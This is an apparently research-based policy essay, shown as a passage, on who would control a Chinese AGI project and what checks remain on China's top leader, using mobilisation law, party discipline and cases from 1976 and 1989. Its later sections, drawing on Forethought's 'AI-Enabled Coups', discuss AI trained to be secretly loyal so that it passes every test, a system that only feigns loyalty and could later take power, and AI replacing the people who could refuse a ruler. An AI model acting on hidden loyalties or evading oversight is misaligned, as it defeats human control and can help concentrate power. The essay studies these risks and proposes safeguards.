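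Xi wants more AI in the army, despite PLA writers' doubts. On 30 July 2026 he told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). His reported remarks were about drones, networks and training, and did not mention AGI.

### What a war would change

In a war, the army could take some of what AI companies make, which it has to buy, borrow or download in peacetime. The National Defence Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, puts the State Council and the CMC jointly in charge of mobilisation. They propose it, the standing committee of the legislature decides, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat to the country requires immediate action, the two bodies may take the necessary measures before the committee decides, while reporting to the legislature at the same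 time.

The law also allows the requisition of civilian resources, which it defines broadly as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that people use for production, services or daily life. It exempts such things as household necessities and the homes of children and old people in care. A data centre clearly falls within the definition. Model weights are less certain to, since the drafters had physical goods in mind, but an army that took the machines would often find the weights stored on them.

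Suppose the Cyberspace Force needed ten thousand AI chips in a private company's data centre. It would state its requirement, and the local government would requisition the chips and give the company a receipt. The company would have to comply, but it could expect to get the chips back after use, with compensation for any damage. The army could also call on the company's staff, because the same law requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with some exceptions.

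These requisition powers are broad, but they were drafted for borrowing trucks and warehouses. The local government collects the goods, and it may want to protect a company that provides jobs and tax revenue. But if soldiers copied a model from a requisitioned server, the army could keep the weights after returning the machine.

War would probably help the army acquire existing models more than it would help it build new ones. Seizing a cluster during a training run could wreck months of work, and the people who understood the run would be the company's engineers. A long confrontation without fighting might favour an army project more, because the leadership would have a reason to hurry and time to organise.

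### Who would build it, and who would trust them

The most obvious objection is that the army does not employ the people who could build an AGI. Probasco and colleagues observe that China's defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies the PLA needs for AI-based warfare, so it has turned to commercial firms. Those same conglomerates made the space programme work. A military AGI project would have to draft researchers from DeepSeek, Alibaba and their rivals, or hire the firms as contractors. If it hired the firms, they would know far more about the system than the officers meant to direct them.

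Defenders of the army case can answer that the PLA need not do the research itself. It could wait until a company had built a very capable model and then take custody of it, much as the Rocket Force holds warheads that civilian physicists designed. This is the most persuasive version of the case, but it implies that someone else would command the project during the years when its builders made most of the choices about the system.

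The purges raise a second objection. The CMC has only two members left, and neither has a background in technology, a problem Wuthnow raised before most of the others were purged. He also pointed out that Xi chairs it only part-time because he also runs the party and the country. He warned that without good supervision, the new forces could become fiefdoms whose leaders hide embarrassing news. That would be particularly bad in an AGI project.

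The third objection is that a leader who has removed his most senior general for disloyalty has an obvious reason to keep the country's most powerful AI system away from his other generals. Jaehwan Lim draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. He sees both the purges and the army's enthusiasm for AI as results of Xi's distrust, since a machine might make up for commanders Xi does not think competent.

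Xi's distrust of the military gives him a reason to keep an AGI from the theatre commanders and the heads of the services, but much less reason to keep it from the Central Military Commission's own staff, who answer to him. He could store the system with the army and reserve its use to himself, as he does with nuclear weapons. But the purges have reached the commission's staff too, so he might prefer to give the system to a civilian security agency.

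### Could a commissar supervise a model?

If the PLA built or held an AGI, its rules would require a party committee and a commissar in the laboratory. No public source describes a commissar supervising an advanced AI model, so what follows is inferred from a commissar's existing duties.

A commissar could oversee the researchers by examining their backgrounds, watching their foreign contacts, hearing complaints and blocking promotions. Orders to copy the model's weights or start a training run could also require both his signature and the commander's, and the computers could enforce this rule by requiring two keys.

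A commissar would find the model itself harder to supervise than an officer, because nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights and engineers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A commissar without technical training would depend on the engineers to design the tests and explain the results. Political examination would help little, since a model can learn to give loyal answers as easily as any others. The engineers would also have the same motive to collude as the officers in Li's account, because a failed test would delay the project and harm everyone's career, including the commissar's.

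The party could train AI specialists as political officers, as it already moves some officers between command and political work. But these specialists would be scarce, and each one appointed would take a researcher away from the project. Most likely, political officers would supervise the staff closely but have little ability to supervise the AI itself.

### The six decisions under army command

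The answers below are inferences from the CMC's powers and the precedents.

| Decision | Who would take it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims and pays | The CMC chairman, from the military budget | His approval of major weapons |
| Who holds the weights | A unit directly under the CMC | The central warhead depot |
| Who allocates computing power | The CMC, from the army's own machines; with the State Council in wartime | The mobilisation law |
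| Who approves training and release | The chairman, on the advice of the equipment department or the science commission | The crewed space programme, for its management |
| Who orders use | The CMC, perhaps with the Standing Committee for the gravest uses | Nuclear authorisation |
| Who can stop the system | The CMC, through the unit that runs the machines | Nuclear command, though a warhead cannot copy itself |

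Civilian use would be the most awkward part of this arrangement. The health ministry might want the system for drug research, but officers and civilian officials are not allowed to involve themselves in each other's work, so the chairman would have to approve this use himself. The space agency has shared its station with foreign astronauts without giving up control. Sharing an AGI would be harder, because a civilian user could learn the army system's capabilities by asking it questions.

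## What checks remain on whoever commands a Chinese AGI effort

A company founder, a party commission and the army would each run an AGI effort differently, but in China all three answer to the same few leaders, and the army answers to one man, the top leader. Some checks would constrain a subordinate, such as a laboratory director, minister or general, who tried to use the system for private ends, but far fewer would constrain the top leader.

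### The party's two answers

In July 1945 Huang Yanpei, an educator visiting the communists' base at Yan'an, asked Mao how his party would escape the cycle in which Chinese dynasties rose, decayed and fell. Mao answered that the people would supervise the government. In 2021 Xi added a second answer, the party's "self-reform". The Central Committee restated both answers at its October 2026 plenum and, in Xinhua's translation, called them "unique discoveries" of the Chinese party.

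Ordinary people have few ways to supervise the government. They can petition officials, or complain online until censors intervene. The best recent evidence that they can influence the top leader comes from late November 2022, when crowds in several cities protested against the strict covid controls that Xi had championed. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December. The protests probably hastened the decision, but the virus was also spreading faster than officials could contain it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the protests mattered. The protesters knew what they were objecting to because the controls kept them locked in their homes, whereas people would have nothing to protest against in a secret AGI project until they felt its effects.

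Self-reform relies mainly on discipline inspection. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection investigates civilian party members, and the CMC has its own inspectors for the army. A case may begin with a complaint, someone else's confession or a visit from an inspection team. The inspectors first check the facts quietly. They need the leadership's approval to open a formal case against a senior official. They can then hold the suspect for months without a lawyer. If they find him guilty, the party punishes him and refers any crimes to prosecutors.

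The party's discipline system works from the top down partly because Xi wanted to fix a fault in it. Local discipline chiefs used to depend on the local party leaders they were supposed to watch. From 2013 the party gave higher-level commissions more say in choosing these chiefs and in handling their cases. Provincial inspectors now have less reason to protect provincial leaders because their own careers depend more on Beijing.

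But this remedy cannot be used against the Party's top leaders, because a serious case against a local leader goes to the commission one level up, and no commission ranks above the Politburo's Standing Committee. The central commission works under the Central Committee, whose general secretary is Xi. The commission's members attended the October plenum without a vote. Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026) lists "adhering to a top-down approach" among the plenum's guiding principles.

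The record of discipline cases matches the rules. Inspectors have removed most of the Central Military Commission since 2023. They were slow to catch corrupt officers, but a general who secretly copied an AGI's weights would still have good reason to fear them. The most senior civilian they have brought down under Xi is Zhou Yongkang, a former security chief who had already retired from the Standing Committee. A court jailed him for life in 2015. No sitting general secretary is known to have faced a discipline case.

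### The chairman and the legislature

Article 94 of the state constitution makes the CMC chairman responsible to the National People's Congress, which elects him and can remove him. In *Civil-Military Relations in China* (1995), the political scientist Jeremy Paltiel calls the state CMC a "legal fiction" and points out that the article does not require the chairman to report to the congress or its standing committee. The cabinet does have to report to the congress on its work. The chairman also nominates the other members of his commission.

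The congress has never removed a CMC chairman. The nearest thing to a test came in May 1989, when some members of its standing committee tried and failed to call an emergency session after the leadership imposed martial law in Beijing. Wan Li, who chaired the congress, was in North America when martial law began, and he endorsed it soon after landing in Shanghai. The party's own rules were hardly a stronger check. Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary, was also a vice-chairman of the CMC, yet he had no part in its deliberations on sending troops into the capital.

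The 1954 constitution failed more openly as a check. It gave command of the armed forces to the state president, who in 1967 was Liu Shaoqi. Mao nevertheless sent the army to support his side in the Cultural Revolution, which Paltiel considers a clear violation of the constitution. Liu could not stop him and died in custody two years later.

In March 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The chairmanship of the Central Military Commission never had a term limit.

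### Choosing and removing the leader

The party's Central Committee formally elects its leader. Since Mao's death, the party has pushed out three leaders: Hua Guofeng in 1981, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao in 1989. Hu and Zhao never chaired the CMC, but Deng, who was behind both removals, did. Paltiel quotes Deng as explaining that the party had stayed stable through the two changes because he was its "core".

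Hua's case is closer to Xi's position, since Hua both led the party and chaired the CMC. But Deng and his allies had already taken most of the real power by the time the Central Committee replaced Hua in June 1981, so the committee was confirming the result of a struggle among senior leaders. No Central Committee since then has removed a leader who also commanded the army.

The Soviet Union offers a more encouraging precedent. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues, with the head of the security police on their side, persuaded the Soviet Central Committee to dismiss him while he held the top posts in both party and government. China's Central Committee formally has the same power, and its members could use it if the men around Xi turned against him.

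Xi's purges have made that less likely. According to Hu Zimo's *The Fifth Plenum* (2026), the October plenum filled empty seats by promoting ten alternates to full membership, passing over five who ranked above them. Under Party rules, alternates fill vacancies in order of the votes they received, so the five may have been in trouble themselves. Members who watch colleagues disappear have little reason to start gauging support for a vote against the leader.

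Between plenums, the Politburo and its Standing Committee are supposed to restrain the top leader by deciding major questions collectively, through discussion and vote. In May 1989 the Standing Committee could not agree on martial law, and Deng, who was not a member, settled the matter. Paltiel concluded that China's core leader goes unchecked unless he has to bargain for agreement among quarrelling organisations.

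Such bargaining can still limit a leader. After 1989 conservative colleagues slowed Deng's market reforms, and early in 1992 he toured southern China to win support for them. This is the last clear case of colleagues holding back a paramount leader. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao also had to share power, but neither had Deng's authority. Nothing comparable has become public under Xi. Since 2017 the other Politburo members have sent him annual written reports on their work, so they account to him more than he does to them. However, the Politburo's discussions are secret, and he may have dropped plans that his colleagues disliked.

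### October 1976

When Mao died on 9 September 1976, four radicals hoped to lead the party: his widow Jiang Qing and her allies Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan. All four sat on the Politburo, and Zhang and Wang also held two of the four remaining seats on its Standing Committee. Hua Guofeng, the premier, and Ye Jianying, a marshal whom the army respected, held the other two.

Hua and Ye worked with Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards, to arrest the other two members of the Standing Committee, Zhang and Wang Hongwen, without a vote. On the evening of 6 October they invited the two men to a meeting about publishing Mao's works, and guards arrested them as they arrived. Other guards seized Yao and Jiang Qing. The rest of the Politburo then approved the arrests and made Hua chairman of both the party and the CMC.

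The episode shows that a small coalition can defeat powerful rivals at the top of the party. But the plotters moved only after Mao died, and they needed both a soldier with his own standing and the man who controlled the guards. Zhang Youxia probably came closest to Ye's position under Xi, and he now faces a criminal case. Such a coalition is therefore a more credible threat to whoever inherits an AGI from Xi than to Xi himself, until that person has had time to choose his own generals and guards.

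### The general who refused

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the best formations in the PLA, left a Beijing hospital to collect his orders. His superiors in the Beijing Military Region told him to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law against student-led protests. According to the record of his court martial, published as Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he asked what the order meant by "other weapons", which were heavy machine guns.

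Xu objected that the protests needed a political solution. He thought that if the leaders had to use force, the police should be enough, and field troops should stop at the edge of the city. He suggested that the Politburo, the State Council and the CMC discuss the plan, and said the National People's Congress could too, because the army had become part of the state system. Prosecutors also accused him of saying that the party should not issue such an order in its own name, a statement that would have challenged the party's right to command. Xu denied having said it.

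Xu refused to lead the operation but, under pressure, telephoned the order to Wang Fuyi, the group army's political commissar. Dual command worked as the party intended, because the formation had a second leader who could act on the order. The next day Xu agreed to accompany his troops, but he was too late. The 38th shot its way into Beijing under a new commander. Soldiers killed hundreds of people across the city, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025). The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

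The leadership seems to have guarded against a wider refusal. Wu Renhua, a historian quoted by The New York Times, thinks leaders may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them sharing their doubts. Commanders also gave the martial law orders orally, leaving no written record. Paltiel cites a count of 21 senior officers who had faced courts martial by December 1989. He also cites the PLA specialist Harlan Jencks, who saw the army's obedience as a professional judgement that a bad policy was better than fighting between factions.

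If Jencks is right, each officer's choice depended on what he expected the others to do. One refusal did little to hinder Deng, but refusals by several commanders at once might have stopped the operation. Fear of such a refusal may also keep leaders from giving some orders, though orders never given leave no evidence. Xu's case suggests that a refusal matters most when the leader cannot easily replace whoever refuses. By that standard, an engineer who understands a training run better than anyone else could be harder to overrule than a general.

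### Experts, honest reports and rivals

A leader also depends on people who know things he does not. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's rush to industrialise from 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the policy. Mao dismissed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Tens of millions of people died of famine. Mao began to retreat from the policy only in late 1960 and accepted some of the blame in early 1962.

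The shortage of honest reports eventually limited Mao, because his policy could not supply grain that existed only in false reports, but it protected no one in the meantime. Similarly, engineers who hid their failures in an AGI project might delay it, or they might persuade a leader to put an unsafe system into use.

Competition between companies gives researchers more protection by letting them choose between employers. It also prevents any founder or minister from keeping the best AI for himself, as long as several companies have similar models and some publish their weights. Baidu was the first large Chinese company to answer ChatGPT, in March 2023, but DeepSeek had overtaken it within two years. Competition restrains Xi less than the people below him, since he can use the state's powers over all the companies at once. This check would disappear if Beijing merged the companies' work into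 a central project.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Advanced AI could weaken several of these checks at once, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to win and keep their allegiance. AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots could do these people's jobs, and its developers could train it to obey one person. The ruler would then no longer need to worry about how many people might refuse to cooperate.

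The study adds two dangers. Whoever builds an AI system could make it secretly loyal to a person or group, so that it passes every test and later acts on their behalf. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into military networks. Someone plotting a coup would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

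An AI openly loyal to one leader might meet less resistance in China than in a democracy. Forethought describes a military AI trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when they conflict. Forethought's main remedy is to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. But Chinese law places the army under the party and gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission the final say in military matters. A system trained to obey that law would rarely have grounds to refuse him.

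AI could also free a ruler from depending on taxpayers. Davidson and his colleagues compare this with oil-rich states, whose governments can often ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. In China, according to Paltiel, dynasties founded by soldiers usually came under the control of civilian officials within a generation, partly because emperors needed those officials to collect revenue. But in 1913 Yuan Shikai, a general who had become president, obtained a large loan from foreign powers, which freed him and his army from depending on the new republic's constitution.

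The last column of the table is an inference from Forethought's argument.

| Check | Whom it binds | Last known to limit a top leader | Likely effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline inspection | Subordinates | Never | Stronger, since AI can search officials' messages and accounts |
| National People's Congress | The leader, on paper | Never | Little change |
| Central Committee | The leader, if his colleagues desert him | 1981 | Weaker, if he can monitor its members |
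| Collective leadership | The leader, when he needs agreement | 1989–92 | Weaker, as he needs fewer of his colleagues' organisations |
| Elite coalition | Mainly a new or weak leader | 1976, against would-be successors | Much weaker, if AI detects plots or replaces the guards |
| Refusal by officers | The leader, if many refuse | No clear case; it failed in 1989 | Much weaker, if machines replace troops |
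| Experts and honest reports | Anyone in charge | 1960–62 | Weaker, once AI can do the research and check the reports |
| Competition between companies | Founders and ministers | No clear case | Weaker, if one developer gets far ahead |

### How far the argument reaches

Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" acknowledges that its argument requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and that AI systems with open or secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once armies and governments use them. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the PLA still consists of people and its public contracts are mostly for small tools, so for now a Chinese leader who wants to use force needs officers to agree.

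A more serious objection is that the leader would still depend on the engineers who train the system to obey him, since they could train it to obey themselves instead. Xi could not tell the difference without experts, whom he would also have to trust. He purged his own General Office, so he might reasonably hesitate to entrust his safety to a laboratory. Davidson and his colleagues reply that AI could eventually replace the engineers too. But the leader would then be relying on systems that no independent person had checked. If such a system only pretended to be loyal, he might seize complete power and later lose it to the system.

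AI would remove a check on China's leaders even though Xu's refusal changed nothing, because Deng still needed many other officers to cooperate. The first force alone was to number 50,000, and each unit needed officers willing to lead it. Deng could replace one general because there were others to choose from, and an automated force would have removed his need for them.

Forethought proposes several safeguards for military AI. No single person should control enough machines to stage a coup, and important orders should need approval from several senior officials. Armies should buy from more than one developer, and every system should have an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The PLA already has a version of shared approval between the commander and the commissar. Xi might adopt the other safeguards because they would protect him from a disloyal general or laboratory. They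 would restrain Xi himself only if someone he could not dismiss controlled at least one of them.

### Limits from abroad

Foreign governments are a more credible check, because American export controls limit the computing power available to any Chinese AGI effort, whoever commands it. In November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the US Commerce Department also tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind.

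These controls can delay an AGI or reduce the number of copies a Chinese leader could run, but they do not affect what he does with the copies he has. They could even weaken a check inside China, if the shortage of chips led Beijing to pool them and so ended the competition between companies.

Diplomacy has concentrated on keeping humans in charge of machines. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.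 relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's account of the meeting mentions no military agreement, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also doesn't seem to want binding international rules, since he rejected global regulation of AI at about the same time (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

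Even a fully verified agreement on these lines would restrain only the AI systems. If a leader ordered an attack and AI systems planned it, chose the targets and carried it out, with nobody else in a position to object, the operation would still satisfy Bessent's formula because a human was involved. Requiring several people's consent would do more, but only if they were independent. China's procedure for launching nuclear weapons already involves both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee, but Xi leads both.

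### What Huntington left to the law

Objective control would not solve this problem even if China achieved it. Atkinson's objection to Huntington's theory was that an army that serves any lawful ruler will serve a bad one too. An AI force that always obeyed its lawful commander and had no political ambitions would fully meet Huntington's standard of obedience, which is why researchers at Forethought want such systems to be able to refuse orders.

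In democracies, restraint on the ruler comes mainly from outside the army. Legislatures control spending, elections can remove the leader, and courts can rule that an order was illegal. Paltiel draws on the English jurist A. V. Dicey, who held that a soldier remains a citizen under the ordinary law. A civilian court may later punish him for what he did under orders, even in an emergency. Each soldier therefore has a reason to ask whether an order is legal, and can defend himself in court if he refuses it. These protections can fail too, and Davidson and his colleagues think AI-enabled coups could happen even in established democracies.

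Chinese soldiers have no such court. A Chinese textbook that Paltiel quotes says military courts must judge independently while obeying the party's leadership. The military court of the Beijing Military Region tried Xu, and the witnesses against him included the region's commissar, deputy commander and chief of staff. Military courts now come under a commission that reports directly to the CMC. An officer who refused the CMC chairman's order to use an AGI against protesters would therefore be tried by judges who answer to that chairman.
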